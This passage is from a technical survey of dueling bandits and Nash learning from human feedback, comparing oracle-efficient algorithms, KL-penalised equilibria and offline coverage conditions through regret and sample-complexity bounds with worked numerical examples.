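This assumes access to a classification oracle, which takes a cost for every option in each of the m contexts and returns the policy with the lowest total cost. Training a classifier is the same kind of problem, with contexts as examples and options as labels. The assumption is idealised because the proofs require the exact minimum, which practical training methods often miss.

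**SparringFPL** has two players play the compact game against each other. For each stored context, each player keeps a running total of how every option would have done against the opponent's past policies. The player then adds random noise to these totals and calls the oracle to find the best policy, a method called Follow the Perturbed Leader (FPL). The output gives equal weight to each policy the first player chose.

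**ProjectedGD** keeps a single mixture and uses the oracle to find the policy that beats it by the most. It then takes a small step that improves the result against that policy. The step usually leads to a point that corresponds to no mixture of policies, so a second loop of oracle calls searches for a nearby point that does. Each loop takes on the order of K⁴/ε² steps, and because the second runs inside the first, the total is on the order of K⁸/ε⁴.

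The table compares the three algorithms, with L short for ln(N/δ) and constants left out.

| | Duels for an ε-approximate winner | Regret over T rounds | Computation for an ε-approximate winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparring with Exp4.P | KL/ε² | √(KTL) | N weights to update after each duel |
| SparringFPL | K²L/ε² | (KT)^(2/3) L^(1/3) | K⁶L/ε⁴ oracle calls |
| ProjectedGD | K²L/ε² | (KT)^(2/3) L^(1/3) | K⁸/ε⁴ oracle calls |

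The number of duels and the regret measure how much data an algorithm uses. If people judge the duels, someone has to pay for each one. Oracle calls reprocess stored outcomes, so they take computing time but no further human judgements. SparringFPL and ProjectedGD use the same data and differ only in computation. ProjectedGD needs fewer oracle calls when K² is smaller than L. With ten options this requires about 10⁴² policies, but specifying one of them takes only 140 bits.

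With ten options, a million policies and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 170 billion oracle calls for SparringFPL and a trillion for ProjectedGD, and each call solves a classification problem over the whole dataset. The oracle methods are meant for lists of policies too long to store in any memory, so for only a million policies it would be far easier to store the weights and use Exp4.P.

Their regret grows as T^(2/3) because they explore first and then play the result, as with a plain list of options. With ten options, a million policies and a million rounds, (KT)^(2/3) L^(1/3) is about 119,000, while √(KTL) is about 13,000. Dudík and colleagues had one algorithm with low regret but impractical computation, and two that were practical to compute but had higher regret. They left open whether a single algorithm could combine low regret with practical computation.

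### Learning the margins instead of choosing from a list

Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, show that the answer is yes under an additional assumption, realizability. Let f*(x) be the average preference matrix in context x. Realizability means that the learner knows a class F of functions from contexts to preference matrices, and that F contains f*. The preferences may still be cyclic. Earlier work on contextual dueling bandits had mostly assumed that each option has an underlying score or that the preferences are convex.

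Realizability allows a stricter kind of regret. Dudík and colleagues measure regret against one policy from the list, which stays the same in all rounds. In best-response regret, the opponent knows f* and picks the best reply to the learner's mixture in each context. With novices and experts, the even mixture of the three fixed rankings has zero expected regret against each of those three policies. But its best-response regret is 0.2 per round, because the opponent answers with A for novices and B for experts.

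A learner with low best-response regret also has low regret compared with any finite list of N policies, up to a term of order √(T ln(N/δ)). The converse fails without realizability. If every context is new and its margins are unrelated to earlier ones, past duels don't help predict the best reply, and Saha and Krishnamurthy note that best-response regret must then grow linearly in T.

The definition of regret also has to average over the learner's random choices. Suppose three options form a cycle in which each always beats the next. Whatever two options the learner picks, some option has an average margin of at least 1/2 against them. But if the learner picks each option with equal probability, its regret is zero when averaged over those random picks.

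Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, relies on a regression oracle, a program that predicts the margin of every pair in the current context and updates its predictions after each duel. Its performance is measured by its squared errors. With the predicted matrix Ŷ in hand, MinMaxDB looks for probabilities p such that, for every option i,

Σ_b Ŷ(i, b) p(b) + 2/(γp(i)) ≤ 5K/γ,

where γ controls how much the learner explores. It then draws both options independently from p and lets them duel.

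The first term is option i's predicted margin over the mixture, so the condition limits how much any option can be predicted to beat the mixture by. The second term keeps the learner from neglecting options that might be good. If i is predicted to lose to the mixture by d, then p(i) must be at least 2/(5K + γd). An option predicted to tie with the mixture therefore has a probability of at least 2/(5K), while a clear loser can have a much smaller probability, but never zero.

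Suitable probabilities always exist, and a standard convex program finds them. The remaining danger is that the predictions are wrong and that i beats the mixture after all. But the learner also draws i, with probability p(i), so a large error in i's margins is likely to show up in the duels. Working this out gives

regret in one round ≤ 5K/γ + (γ/4) × expected squared error of the prediction for the duel.

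Now let Q bound the total squared error over T rounds. The regret is at most 5KT/γ + γQ/4, and the best choice of γ turns this into √(5KTQ). For a finite class F, an oracle exists for which Q is of order ln|F|, so the regret is of order

√(KT ln|F|).

This regret bound grows as √T, like that of Exp4.P, but the algorithm achieves it without storing a weight for every policy. Apart from the time spent in the oracle, the computation grows only polynomially with K. Dividing the bound by T shows that reaching an average best-response regret of ε takes on the order of K ln|F|/ε² duels.

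The main term now depends on the size of F instead of the number of policies. If the margins are linear in d known features of the context and the pair, the regret is of order √(dKT log(T/d)). If there is no context and F contains all preference matrices, ln|F| is of order K² up to logarithms, and the regret becomes √(K³T), which is K times that of plain sparring.

Saha and Krishnamurthy also describe a method, taken from research on multi-step games, that adds a confidence margin to each estimate and then finds a joint distribution from which neither player gains by deviating. In the linear case, its regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, which is lower when there are more options than features.

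The results are hard to compare directly because a classification oracle searches for a good policy, while a regression oracle predicts margins. If F is wrong, the guarantee for MinMaxDB does not apply, but the bounds of Dudík and colleagues hold even if every policy on the list is poor.

### The gap that remains without realizability

Saha and Krishnamurthy show why the usual proofs fail to establish that a learner can achieve regret of order √T without realizability while using only an oracle. The efficient methods for ordinary contextual bandits estimate every policy's regret to within about 1/√T. With duels, such estimates can require too many comparisons.

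Suppose a beats b every time, a ties with c, and b beats c by a tiny margin. To find out how far c is from optimal, the learner has to make b and c duel. Each of these duels adds at least about 1/2 to the regret, because b always loses to a. Estimating the margin to within 1/√T takes on the order of T duels, so the regret grows in proportion to T. This rules out the intermediate estimates, but an algorithm that doesn't need them might still succeed.

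Recent work has narrowed the gap for ordinary bandits, where the learner sees the reward of one option. Banihashem and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, obtain regret of order √(KT ln N), up to logarithmic factors in K and T, with an oracle and without realizability. Their learner must be able to draw extra contexts, and an adversary must fix all the losses before play begins. The theorem doesn't directly apply to duels, because in sparring each learner's losses depend on what its opponent does, and the opponent reacts to earlier rounds.

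*Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) allows losses that react to the past, and its learner needs no extra contexts. For K options, the learner's regret is of order (KT)^(2/3) (ln N)^(1/3), up to logarithms. Sparring two such learners should give the same rate as SparringFPL. They would need at most 2K oracle calls per round, or 2KT in total, instead of a number that grows as T^(4/3). So for opponents that react, the known savings are in computation, and the gap in data requirements between T^(2/3) and √T regret remains.

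### Later results for preferences that may run in cycles

Several later papers keep the assumption of a known class of preference functions and penalise the players for moving far from a reference policy. The intended application is language models, with prompts as contexts. An early example, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), assumes a finite class of preference functions and defines its target as the von Neumann winner of the penalised game. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reports regret of order log T for general preferences, where earlier results had implied √T.

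Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show where the faster rate comes from. They describe each option in its context by a vector φ of d features. The probability that a beats b is an increasing function of φ(a)ᵀΘφ(b), where Θ is an unknown antisymmetric matrix. The model allows cycles even with two features, as in the earlier matrix of five options around a circle. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) also uses features, but it assigns them to pairs of options and targets the Borda winner.

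In the penalised game, a small error in Θ leads to a policy close to the equilibrium, and the best reply to that policy is also close to the equilibrium. The opponent's gain is therefore proportional to the square of the error. After t duels the squared error is of order 1/t, so the sum over T rounds grows as log T. Without the penalty, the best reply can be far away even when the error is tiny, so the gain is proportional to the error itself, which is of order 1/√t, and the sum grows as √T.

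For a penalty of strength λ, Lee and colleagues prove regret of order

d⁴ (log T)²/(λC) or d² √(T/C), whichever is smaller,

up to logarithmic factors. C measures how well the features of the available options cover all d directions. Their regret counts only one of the learner's two policies, the one it would eventually use. The result holds for a broad family of penalties, including Kullback-Leibler divergence.

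The logarithmic bound applies to the penalised game, whose winner can lose to other policies in the original game. A smaller λ brings the two games' winners closer but raises the bound. To guarantee an ε-approximate von Neumann winner of the original game, λ generally has to shrink in proportion to ε. The average regret after T duels, which is of order 1/(λT), must also be below ε, so the number of duels needed is again of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

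## Nash learning from human feedback with new comparisons

A language model is a policy that, given a prompt, draws a response from a probability distribution over possible responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defines a game between two such policies, in which prompts are the contexts and responses are the options. The payoff W(π, ρ) to policy π against policy ρ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers π's response to ρ's, averaged over prompts. Since W is one half plus half the expected margin, a policy that maximizes its worst-case payoff is a von Neumann winner over policies.

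The more common approach first fits a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then trains the language model to score highly. Single scores can't represent a cycle of preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people, who each care about only one pair of responses. Type 1 prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 prefers 1 to 3, and type 3 prefers 3 to 2. If the types are almost equally common, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of about 1/3, which changes smoothly with the shares of the types. A policy that maximises the score always gives the same response, and a tiny change in the population can change which one.

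A pairwise preference model doesn't necessarily need more data than a reward model, even though it has more to learn. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* reports a test of both kinds of model, trained from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the same comparisons. The pairwise model picked the better response in 94.8% of reasoning problems, compared with 87.8% for the reward model, and the two were close on other kinds of prompt.

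The von Neumann winner changes smoothly in the example with three types because the margins there are all close to 1/3. But in the cycle among A, B and C, it jumps when the near-tie reverses.

### Adding a penalty

Munos and colleagues also study a game that penalises both players for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The payoff becomes

J(π, ρ) = W(π, ρ) − λ KL(π, π_ref) + λ KL(ρ, π_ref).

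KL(π, π_ref) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over responses a drawn from π. The weight of the penalty is λ. Most of the papers below use η = 1/λ, so a large η means a weak penalty. One reason for the penalty is that a preference model is usually most accurate on responses like those it was trained on, which often come from the reference policy.

The penalised game always has a unique equilibrium π*. For a given prompt, the equilibrium probability of a response a is proportional to

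π_ref(a) × exp(η W(a, π*)).

Unlike a von Neumann winner, this policy always gives positive probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, however often that response loses. Each response's probability stays within a factor of e^η of its reference probability, because W lies between 0 and 1. The equilibrium also depends on the reference policy, which has no role in the original game.

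The table shows the equilibrium when the reference policy picks A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Each cell gives the probabilities of A, B and C in that order.

| λ | B leads A by 0.02 | A leads B by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36, 0.31, 0.33 | 0.36, 0.31, 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.54, 0.25, 0.21 | 0.57, 0.24, 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.55, 0.42, 0.03 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 |
| No penalty | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 1, 0, 0 |

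With λ = 0.1, a learner that gets the order of the nearly tied options A and B wrong still outputs almost the right policy, so it doesn't need the thousands of duels it would take to tell which is ahead. But the equilibrium it learns can be beaten, unlike a von Neumann winner. When B leads A, option A beats the equilibrium for λ = 0.1 by a margin of about 0.08, and the one for λ = 0.01 by about 0.004.

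The penalised payoff of π* is at least 1/2 against every policy ρ, so by the formula for J, ρ can beat π* by an expected margin of at most 2λ KL(ρ, π_ref). For a policy that always picks one of the three options, the divergence is ln 3, or about 1.1, so the limit is 0.22 for λ = 0.1 and 0.022 for λ = 0.01. For a language model that always gives one particular long response, the divergence can be in the hundreds. The guarantee is therefore most useful against policies whose divergence from the reference is at most some moderate D.

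### Optimisation steps and human comparisons

Computing the equilibrium of a known game takes optimisation steps, while learning the game takes human comparisons. The main theorem of Munos and colleagues concerns only the optimisation steps. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, starts with some policy π₁ and repeats two operations, where s is a step size that shrinks over time:

1. It blends the current policy with the reference policy by giving each response a weight of π_t(a)^(1−sλ) × π_ref(a)^(sλ) and rescaling the weights to add up to one.
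2. It multiplies each response's probability in this blend by exp(s × W(a, blend)) and rescales again.

With s = 2/(λ(t + 2)) at step t, they prove that

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(λ²(T + 1)).

This guarantee applies to the current policy, whereas sparring's applies only to the average of all past play. That is an advantage for language models, because storing many old versions of a large model takes a lot of memory. About 80,000 steps are enough to bring the divergence down to 0.01 when λ = 0.1, and about 8 million are enough when λ = 0.01.

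None of these steps requires a new human judgement, because a preference model trained beforehand supplies W. The theorem assumes that model is exact. If its win probabilities are off by up to e, the resulting policy can fall short by up to e in the real game, however many steps the computer takes. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* makes the same distinction, describing its statistical results as complementary to the optimisation results of Munos and colleagues. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* classes two later papers by Zhang and co-authors (2024 and 2025) as mainly about computing the equilibrium.

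### Learning the preferences in batches

There are so many possible responses that people will rarely compare the same two twice, so a bound that grows with the number of options K is useless here. A learner has to generalise from one pair of responses to others. The usual assumption is again realizability, which here means that the true preference function is one of N candidates, and the bounds depend on N only through its logarithm.

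*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), by Wang, Liu and Jin, was an early study of this learning problem. According to Munos and colleagues, it reduces the problem to finding an equilibrium in a special class of two-player games with several steps. Its method has no KL penalty, and the learner updates the policy after every comparison, which is impractical for a large language model.

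*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* instead collects comparisons in batches. In each round, a policy called the main agent plays the penalised equilibrium of the preference function that best fits the data so far. A second policy, the enhancer, looks for responses whose results against the main agent are still uncertain. It maximises the ratio of how much a candidate preference function can disagree with the current estimate on new pairs to how much it disagreed on earlier ones. The two policies then answer m prompts, and people choose between their responses.

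The analysis relies on the eluder coefficient d, which limits how often new comparisons can be surprising given the earlier ones. It caps the sum of the squared ratios over all T rounds, counting no round as more than 1. If T is at least 2d, the squared ratio must be at most 1/2 in some round, and in that round the main agent's estimate is reliable even for opponents it has hardly met. With probability at least 1 − δ, the main agent from at least one round is within Δ of the penalised game's value against every opponent, provided that

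m = 18T ln(2TN/δ)/Δ².

The total number of comparisons is T times m, or about 72d² ln(4dN/δ)/Δ². For d = 10, a million candidate functions, Δ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is about 59 million, in 20 batches of just under 3 million each.

The theorem doesn't identify the good round, so the algorithm picks a policy with a validation set. The formula doesn't count any comparisons needed for that step. The theorem also assumes that the learner can compute each equilibrium exactly, but an optimisation method such as Nash-MD can only approximate it.

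The practical version replaces the enhancer with a tournament, in which the main agent writes four responses and the best one becomes the opponent's answer. After three rounds, the model won 78% of comparisons against a model trained on a single fixed set. A preference model was the judge in both training and this test. The tournaments gave the online method more judgements than the fixed set contained, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better comparisons.

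### Why a penalty can make regret logarithmic

The bound above grows as 1/Δ², as it would without a penalty. A sharper analysis is possible because the penalty limits the opponent's gain to the order of the squared estimation error. For the KL penalty and a single prompt, the proof by Lee and colleagues simplifies to a few steps.

Let π be the equilibrium of the estimated game and ρ the best reply to π in the true game. Let the shortfall X be the amount by which the true payoff J(π, ρ) is below 1/2. Suppose the estimated win probability of π against any single response is off by at most e.

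In the estimated game, no opponent can push the payoff of π below 1/2. The penalties are the same in both games, so X can be no larger than the estimation error for π against ρ. By antisymmetry, the error for π against itself is zero. Only the difference between ρ and π therefore matters, and

X ≤ e‖ρ − π‖,

where ‖ρ − π‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

The penalty keeps this distance small. An opponent that copied π would hold the payoff to exactly 1/2, so switching to ρ improves the opponent's result by X. Because ρ is the best reply and the KL penalty is curved, the improvement is at least (λ/2)‖ρ − π‖². Combining the two inequalities gives

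X ≤ 2e²/λ.

X is at most the error e even without a penalty, so the new bound is better only when e is less than λ/2.

If the squared error after t duels is c²/t for some constant c, the shortfall is at most 2c²/(λt), and summing this over T duels gives regret of order (log T)/λ.

### Greedy sampling

To use this inequality, the learner must keep errors small on the responses its policy is likely to give. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that a simple method does this without an enhancer or a bonus for uncertainty. In each round, the learner samples one response from the equilibrium of the best-fitting preference function and another from the reference policy. A person picks one, and the learner refits the function.

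Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, explain why this can work. Any candidate equilibrium is within a factor of e^η of the reference policy, so any two candidates are within a factor of e^(2η) of each other. The policies from earlier rounds have therefore already tried whatever the current one favours, at least occasionally. The current squared error is at most e^(2η) times the average squared error over the earlier rounds, which after t duels is of order ln(NT/δ)/t. The shortfall is in turn at most 2ηe^η times the current squared error. Summing over the rounds gives regret of order

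ηe^(3η) × log T × ln(NT/δ).

Unlike the original paper's bound, this one doesn't contain d. The original paper's main theorem states the dependence on η as e^η, but according to Wang and colleagues, the full factor in its proof is ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η).

Exponential factors like these can easily cancel the benefit of a slower growth in T. With λ = 0.1, ηe^(3η) is about 10¹⁴. This is not an unusually weak penalty. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* compared KL weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on a fixed dataset, and the model trained with 0.1 won 67% of comparisons against the one with 0.5 and 77% against the one with 1. (That implementation averages log-probabilities over the length of a response, so its weights don't correspond exactly to λ.)

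Simulations support greedy sampling when the penalty is strong. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reports that, with six options and λ = 1, greedy sampling's regret was slightly higher than that of more cautious methods but grew at nearly the same rate. Wang and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 in a problem with three contexts, three options and 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had lower regret for small and moderate η, but a method that deliberately explores did better when η was large and the penalty was therefore weak. The learner in this experiment saw numerical rewards instead of duels. The experiment also had too few options to show whether the number of comparisons grows exponentially in η or whether the exponential comes from the proof.

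The regret in these papers, like Lee and colleagues' regret, counts only one of the two responses in each duel. In greedy sampling, the uncounted response always comes from the reference policy. If the regret counted both responses, it would usually grow in proportion to T. Leaving one out makes little difference when paid labellers compare the responses, but it matters when the comparisons come from ordinary users who want a good answer.

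### Avoiding the exponential factor

Wang and colleagues also analyse GP-UCB, which adds deliberate exploration to the general preference setting. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order

ηd or √(dT), whichever is smaller.

It therefore has the logarithmic rate when the penalty is strong and the usual √T rate when the penalty is weak, with no exponential factor in either case. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee only when e^(3η) log T is smaller than d.

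Lee and colleagues' bound for preferences that depend on features of the responses has a similar form. Their learner draws one response from the current equilibrium and the other from a policy whose responses cover all feature directions. The coverage constant C is at most 1/d, where d is now the number of features. The factor d⁴/C in the logarithmic bound is therefore at least d⁵, or 100,000 for ten features.

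They also analyse a method that explores for a fixed number of duels and then commits to one policy. It takes advantage of preferences that depend on only a few combinations of features, so that their matrix Θ has a low rank of at most 2r. Leaving out logarithms, the exploration phase needs about

ηr/(C⁴Δ) or r/(C⁴Δ²) duels, whichever is smaller,

to reach a shortfall of Δ. The number of features doesn't appear directly, but it returns through C. Even for well-spread features, C is about 1/d, so 1/C⁴ is about d⁴.

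The table converts these results into the number of duels needed for a shortfall of Δ in the penalised game. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, including ln N.

| Method | What replaces K | Duels |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent and enhancer | d² | d²/Δ² |
| Greedy sampling, original analysis | (ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η))d | (ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η))d/Δ |
| Greedy sampling, newer analysis | ηe^(3η) | ηe^(3η)/Δ |
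| GP-UCB | d, with a factor of η at the faster rate | ηd/Δ or d/Δ² |
| Greedy sampling with feature coverage | d⁴/C, with a factor of η at the faster rate | ηd⁴/(CΔ) or d⁴/(CΔ²) |

In the last row, d is the number of features, and in the other rows it is a version of the eluder coefficient. These quantities are small only if the preferences have a simple structure. If the margins for different pairs of the K options are unrelated, the eluder coefficient is of order K², and sparring over the K options has a much better guarantee.

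### What happens when the penalty shrinks

To approach the von Neumann winner, λ has to shrink along with ε, which brings the number of duels back to order 1/ε². The inequalities above show how large the constant is. Suppose the learner wants a policy that loses by a margin of at most ε to any policy within divergence D of the reference. If its shortfall in the penalised game is Δ, the margin by which it can lose is at most

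2Δ + 2λD.

The first term comes from the limited number of comparisons and the second from the penalty.

By the inequality X ≤ 2e²/λ, a shortfall of Δ takes 2c²/(λΔ) duels. This number is smallest when the two terms share the tolerance equally, so that Δ = ε/4 and λ = ε/(4D). The total is then

32Dc²/ε².

Without the penalty, the shortfall is at most e, the margin is at most 2e, and 4c²/ε² duels are enough. The penalty therefore improves the guarantee only if D is less than 1/8, which requires every competing policy to be very close to the reference. For A, B and C with an even reference policy, D is ln 3, and the guarantee requires nearly nine times as many duels with the penalty as without it.

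A better proof could reduce the constant, but it couldn't give a 1/ε rate that holds for every preference matrix. The earlier lower bound for cycles with margins close to 0.4 still applies, because adding a penalty to the learner's objective doesn't make the duels more informative.

The result is much worse for greedy sampling. With D = 1 and ε = 0.1, λ can be at most 0.05 even if the penalty uses the entire tolerance, so η is at least 20 and e^(3η) is at least about 10²⁶. If the two terms share the tolerance equally, η is 40 and the factor is about 10⁵². In this range, the logarithmic bound gives no useful guarantee for any feasible number of comparisons.

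Again ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound for GP-UCB becomes 16Dd/ε² at the equal split, or 4d/ε² if the learner makes the penalty negligible and uses the √T bound. The guarantee for the main agent and enhancer doesn't depend on λ, so the earlier figure of 59 million comparisons also applies when the penalty is negligible. A shortfall of 0.05 in win probability then corresponds to a margin of 0.1.

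The faster rate is useful when the developer wants the penalised policy itself, for example because the reference policy is known to be safe. With λ = 0.1, the simplified bound requires 2,000c² duels for a precise answer (Δ = 0.01), compared with 10,000c² without using the penalty. For a rougher answer (Δ = 0.05), both bounds require 400c².

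## Nash learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Developers often train a model on a fixed set of comparisons and cannot collect more, which is called offline learning. The number of labels is then of little use unless we also know which pairs were labelled. If a meets b in a share q(a, b) of the labelled pairs, a dataset of n labels contains about n × q(a, b) duels between them. If that share is zero, the dataset contains no duels between a and b, however large n is. The earlier methods avoid this problem by choosing pairs as they go or, like uniform exploration, by including every pair from the start.

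### A challenger missing from the data

Suppose a dataset contains a million duels between A and B, which tie exactly, and none with a third option, C. Both of these preference matrices fit the data:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 0 | 0 |
| **A over C** | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| **B over C** | −0.6 | 0.2 |

A is a von Neumann winner in the first case but loses to C by 0.6 in the second, and the reverse is true of B. The data look the same in both cases, however many duels between A and B they include, so the learner has to give the same answer. Its safest choice is to play C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, but in each case some option still beats this mix by 0.1.

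A and B each make up half of the responses, so the dataset covers the winner's option very well, but it lacks evidence about how A and B do against C. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove that learning can fail despite good coverage of the winner, even when the learner knows that the true preferences are one of only two candidates. In their construction, the data policy gives each of the winner's options at least half the probability that the winner does. Yet for any number of labels, the best challenger's expected margin over the learner's policy is at least 1/16 in one of the two cases.

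The idea comes from *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022), which uses two-by-two games in which the data reveal only three of the four payoffs. The fourth payoff determines whether the equilibrium is the first option for both players or the second option for both. These payoff tables are not antisymmetric, so Huang and colleagues needed a new construction for preferences.

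### Covering every challenger

Cui and Du's condition, called unilateral concentration, requires the dataset to cover every combination in which one player uses the equilibrium strategy and the other uses any strategy. For duels, this means that every option in the winner's support must be compared with every other option. If the winner mixes three out of a hundred options, 294 of the 4,950 pairs are necessary. The other 4,656 pairs, between options outside the support, can be missing. If there are several winners, the dataset needs to cover only one of them in this way.

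The degree of coverage also matters. For duels, the coefficient that Cui and Du call unilateral concentrability is, up to a factor of two for the order of the options,

C = the largest value of w(a)/q(a, b) over all pairs of different options,

where w is the winner. If A is the only option in the winner's support and meets each of 99 rivals in 1% of the labelled pairs, C is 100. If A never meets one of them, C is infinite. The learner can count the pairs in its dataset, but it can't calculate C without knowing the winner.

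Cui and Du prove that no weaker coverage condition is enough for all zero-sum games, because a single missing combination can make the equilibrium impossible to find.

Maximising a single reward requires much less. Suppose each option has a fixed score, and A and B tie for the highest. Then either is a best choice, and C's exact score doesn't matter. In the game above, by contrast, C's results determine whether A or B is the better choice.

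For rewards, Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average of π(a)/π_ref(a) over responses a drawn from the target policy π, where π_ref is the policy that generated the data. If the target always gives a response that π_ref gives 1% of the time, the coefficient is 100. The number of labels a suitably cautious method needs depends on this coefficient for the target policy but not for other policies. A method that maximizes its fitted reward function without this caution may need good coverage of every policy it could choose.

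Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so some definitions also involve a second policy. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) takes one from Zhan and co-authors that measures how well the data determine the difference in reward between the target policy and a fixed baseline policy. In a game, every possible challenger takes the place of that baseline.

### Pessimism

A rarely tested option can look much better than it is. If it wins all three of its duels with A, its estimated margin is 1. Pessimism means valuing each comparison at the low end of its confidence interval instead. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval whose low end is about −0.57, so three wins are not enough to make the option attractive.

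Let P̂(a, b) be the estimated margin and u(a, b) the half-width of its confidence interval. A pessimistic learner works with

L(a, b) = P̂(a, b) − u(a, b)

for each ordered pair of different options. Both L(a, b) and L(b, a) are low, so this matrix is not antisymmetric. The learner picks the mixture ŵ whose worst result in L is best. If all the intervals contain the true margins, then against any challenger the true margin of ŵ is at least

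min over b of Σₐ ŵ(a) L(a, b) ≥ min over b of Σₐ w(a) L(a, b) ≥ −2 × max over b of Σₐ w(a) u(a, b).

The first inequality holds because ŵ is the best mixture for L. The second holds because L is at most 2u below the true margin and no option beats w. The bound depends only on the intervals between the winner's options and their challengers, so missing data on other pairs doesn't weaken it.

Cui and Du use the same principle for games with several steps, computing a pessimistic value for each player. With a single step and K options per player, their bound implies that on the order of CK²/ε² labels are enough for an error of ε. They leave open whether the factor of K² is necessary.

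Language models again have too many possible responses for a bound that depends on K to be useful. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* therefore also gives an offline method for a class of N candidate preference functions, one of which is true. The method finds the function that best fits the labels and keeps every candidate whose predictions on the dataset are close enough to that function's predictions. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case over all remaining candidates and challengers.

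With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's shortfall in the KL-penalised game is at most

4 √(2 C ln(N/δ)/n).

Here C compares the squared error that a candidate could make about the equilibrium policy's result against a challenger with its average squared error on the dataset. The formula uses the worst candidate and the worst challenger. A shortfall of Δ therefore takes

n = 32 C ln(N/δ)/Δ²

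labels. For a million candidates, Δ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is about 215,000 × C. The online bound for the same inputs was 59 million with an eluder coefficient of 10, so the offline bound is lower if C is below about 270. But an offline learner has no way to reduce C.

The same paper argues that C is probably very large for real language models. It cites a training run in which the new policy's probability for a response was on average more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times the original policy's. It also reports an average KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 2 billion. Both figures compare the probabilities of exact responses, whereas C measures errors in predicted preferences. The paper does not measure C directly, and C could be much smaller for a preference model that generalises well from one response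 to another.

### A challenger in 1% of the pairs

Suppose three options A, B and C form a cycle where every margin is 0.4, and there is a fourth option, D. Of the labelled pairs, 99% are among A, B and C, and the remaining 1% pair D with each of them equally often. To make the task as easy as possible, the learner is told to play A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, so it only has to estimate how this mixture does against D.

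The estimate is a weighted average of D's results against the three options. By Hoeffding's inequality, getting it to within ε with error probability δ takes

n = (2 ln(2/δ)/ε²) × Σₐ w(a)²/q(a, D)

labels. Each q(a, D) is 1/300, so the sum is 3 × (1/9) × 300 = 100. The first factor is the usual 738 duels for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and the dataset has to be a hundred times as large.

| Share of pairs with D | Labels for an accuracy of 0.1 | Labels for an accuracy of 0.02 |
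|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 37,000 |
| 10% | 7,400 | 184,000 |
| 1% | 74,000 | 1.8 million |
| 0.1% | 740,000 | 18 million |

With a 1% share and 74,000 labels, each pair among A, B and C gets about 24,000 duels, but 46 are enough to tell which option in a pair wins more often. Nearly all the labels go to pairs where this is already clear.

How D's comparisons are split among its opponents matters as much as D's total share of the pairs. Suppose D still appears in 1% of the pairs, but 98% of those are against A and 1% each are against B and C. The sum rises from 100 to about 2,230, and an accuracy of 0.1 now takes 1.6 million labels. The results against A are very precise, but they make up only a third of the mixture's result.

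The coefficient C in the bound for N candidate functions can be as large as this sum if the candidates can change D's margins without affecting any others. If C is 100, the earlier bound of 215,000 labels becomes 21.5 million. A preference model could need fewer labels if it inferred D's results from those of similar responses, but its guarantee would then depend on similar responses having similar results.

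A learner that can choose which duels to label needs far fewer of them. A dataset of 10,000 duels includes about 100 with D, which leaves an uncertainty of ±0.27. Reducing it to ±0.1 takes 638 more duels if the learner can request D against the three options equally often, but about 64,000 more if the new data have the same composition as the old.

### Using the KL penalty instead of pessimism

Pessimism is hard to apply to a large model because the learner has to search all plausible preference functions for the worst case. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) shows that the penalised game can be solved without it. The method fits a payoff function to the labels by least squares and then computes the equilibrium of the fitted game, with no allowance for uncertainty.

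The analysis assumes unilateral coverage, which is measured by how much an average error can grow between the dataset and pairs of responses where one comes from the equilibrium policy π* and the other from any policy. Because of the penalty, π* gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. If the margins of different pairs are unrelated, the dataset must therefore contain every pair of these responses, including those that π* almost never gives.

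The proof uses antisymmetry and the penalty much as the earlier one for new comparisons does, but it only needs a bound on the errors against π*. Let E be the largest error in the estimated payoff of any single response against π*, for a given prompt. The learned policies' total distance from the true equilibrium, summed over the two players, is at most 2ηE, where η is again the inverse of the penalty's weight, and each player's shortfall is at most

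(2η + 10η³) E²,

averaged over prompts. Since the squared error of a least-squares fit falls as 1/n, the two players' combined shortfall is of order

(η + η³) C ln(N/δ)/n.

The number of labels therefore grows as 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ². A self-play version approximates the equilibrium in T optimisation steps, which adds an error of order η/√T but needs no further labels.

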